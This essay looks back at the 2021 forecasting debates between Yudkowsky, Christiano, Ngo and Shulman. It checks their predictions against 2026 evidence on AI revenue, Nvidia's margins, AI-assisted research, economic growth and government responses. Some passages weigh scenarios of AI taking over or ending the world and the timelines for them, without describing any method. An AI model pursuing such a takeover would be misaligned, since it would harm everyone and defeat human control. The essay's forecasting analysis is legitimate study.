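So far, the leading research is in the centre. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on one independent index on 28 October 2026, and less than three weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). Spending is also enormous. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026).

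In 2021 Christiano described a future in which AI attracts trillions in investment and probably earns trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Investment is now approaching what Christiano described, but income is not. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $10 billion. At that rate, their combined revenue is a little over $100 billion a year.

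Christiano's more exact forecasts did worse. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach annual revenue somewhere below $10 million and then double it every year. Five years of doubling from $10 million would give $320 million a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. That includes revenue from products other than coding, but the gap is too large for those to explain.

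Yudkowsky had suggested a bet in which Christiano took that curve and he took "literally anything else but that". Christiano thought this unfair, since disappointing sales would not surprise him much, but a big jump in value would. Income then rose much faster than Christiano had guessed, but it rose gradually, as he expected, and did not leap from nothing to $17 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third.

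He also predicted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, would fall behind other companies that benefit from AI. He estimated that it sold its chips at ten times their cost, and thought competitors would erode this markup. He suggested comparing its shares with those of TSMC, which manufactures its chips. Both companies' shares fell over the next year, Nvidia's by more, so he was right at first. But Nvidia was worth slightly less than TSMC when he spoke, and more than three times as much when it passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Nvidia's gross margin also rose, according to its accounts, from 65% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 to 75% three years later.

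This miss also matters for Christiano's picture of AI, which depends on competitors quickly catching up with anyone who earns unusual profits. Competitors caught up quickly in language models, but for several years they failed to catch up in the chips those models run on.

### AI that does AI research

Christiano expected coding assistants to speed up AI research well before any AI could take over the world. To Yudkowsky, AI doing all AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world.

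AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Waiting would have little point if the models made no difference to that research.

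This is close to what Christiano described, but his test required the entire field to move twice as fast after allowing for every real bottleneck, and a count of lines of code can't show that. If AI writes the code in a minute but the experiment still takes a week, the project speeds up only a little. AI has given useful help for years without being able to take over. It is not yet clear whether it will double the speed of research years before it can take over.

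He also gave Yudkowsky some figures that will be easier to check. He thought that by the time AI is driving its own progress, making and improving computer hardware and software would probably account for 10–20% of the economy. He added that visiting alien accountants would value the companies involved at more than 80% of everything.

### An economy that has hardly changed

Yudkowsky's prediction about economic growth has held up. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put world growth at 3.3% in 2024 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, about the same as before the conversations. According to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), only a quarter of US businesses use AI. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

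This also fits Yudkowsky's explanation, which included slow adoption by companies as well as regulation. But it does little to favor his view over Christiano's, because Christiano expected the rapid growth to come later. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky was less sure than his vivid "mainline" scenario suggests. He told Ngo that he was not confident that there would be no growth boom. In November he added that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" if people spent five years using AI that greatly increased growth.

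Ngo asked what impressive technology might go on sale before the end. Yudkowsky suggested, as science fiction, anime companions that hold remarkably humanlike conversations, because companies could sell them without regulatory approval. Later that day, he told Christiano that by 2031 such companions might run on GPT-6, cause a loud and arguably justified moral panic, and earn $100 billion a year.

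The panic came early. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harms that included encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide, as Tech Policy Press (October 2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The $100 billion is a long way off. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over $1 billion, went bankrupt the same month, and a buyer has bid just over $32 million for its platform. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for choosing the right product, though he offered it only as a possibility.

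Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialized driverless cars. Waymo was already selling driverless rides in part of Arizona at the time, and has since expanded to several other cities. Two months after the conversation, before the log came out, Yudkowsky called the remark incautious and changed "expect" to "would not be the least bit surprised if", so a critic who quotes only the first version is judging a claim he had already withdrawn.

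By 2024, general chatbots could translate ordinary text between major languages almost instantly, at about the level Christiano had predicted. He had expected Google to lead with a combination of known methods, and had not foreseen that the best translators would be general-purpose models.

### Have governments responded?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that his simplest guess about how governments would react to AGI was "They don't." He thought it more than 50% likely that any particular government, such as Britain's or the United States', would prepare no more effectively than it had for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. He said two cabinet officials somewhere might have a high-level discussion.

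Governments have already done more than that. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, which the United States and China both attended. Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models, and no government tested mortgages this way before 2007. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

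According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of the US Congress have made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. Yudkowsky's forecast was about effective preparation, which nobody can judge until a crisis tests it.

Yudkowsky also expected governments to do "exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way". He deserves little credit for this prediction, because it is so broad that almost any blunder would fit it. One possible example is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its AI. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. Yudkowsky admitted to Ngo that he had not foreseen COVID lockdowns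 or even realized they were an option.

Ngo expected governments and society to put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. They haven't yet. He thought an effort on the scale of the one against climate change was plausible but not likely. Yudkowsky answered that only an effort like that of the Second World War would gain much time, and that nobody would come close to it before the end.

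Shulman did persuade Yudkowsky to soften one part of this view. Advanced chips depend on a single chain of suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Shulman thought that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the rest of the world could replace them in ten years but not in two. Yudkowsky agreed, and concluded that controlling AI chips might take an effort closer in scale to the First World War than the Second, at least for a while.

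The United States has since used this bottleneck to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, without using military force. But some chips still get past the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers do appear to be moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Controls that slow one rival are also much easier to agree on than a limit that would bind the country imposing it.

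### Forecasts without a date

Yudkowsky estimated that less than five years would pass between roughly human AGI and AI that can end the world, but he never said what would count as roughly human AGI. Someone who counts GPT-4, from March 2023, would call him wrong if no AI can end the world by March 2028. Someone who counts only the agents of 2026 would wait until 2031, and someone who thinks today's models still lack a human kind of generality would say the five years haven't begun.

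People also remember Yudkowsky as giving a date he did not give. In the September debate, Cotra took him to think there was more than a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, but Bensinger added a note in November saying that this was a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky did give Ngo a rough estimate, below 10%, of the chance that some unexpected development, his "miracle", would save humanity. He put it that low mostly because people were so poorly prepared to take advantage of one.

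Yudkowsky has one bet with a fixed date. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100 in 2017, and he will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.
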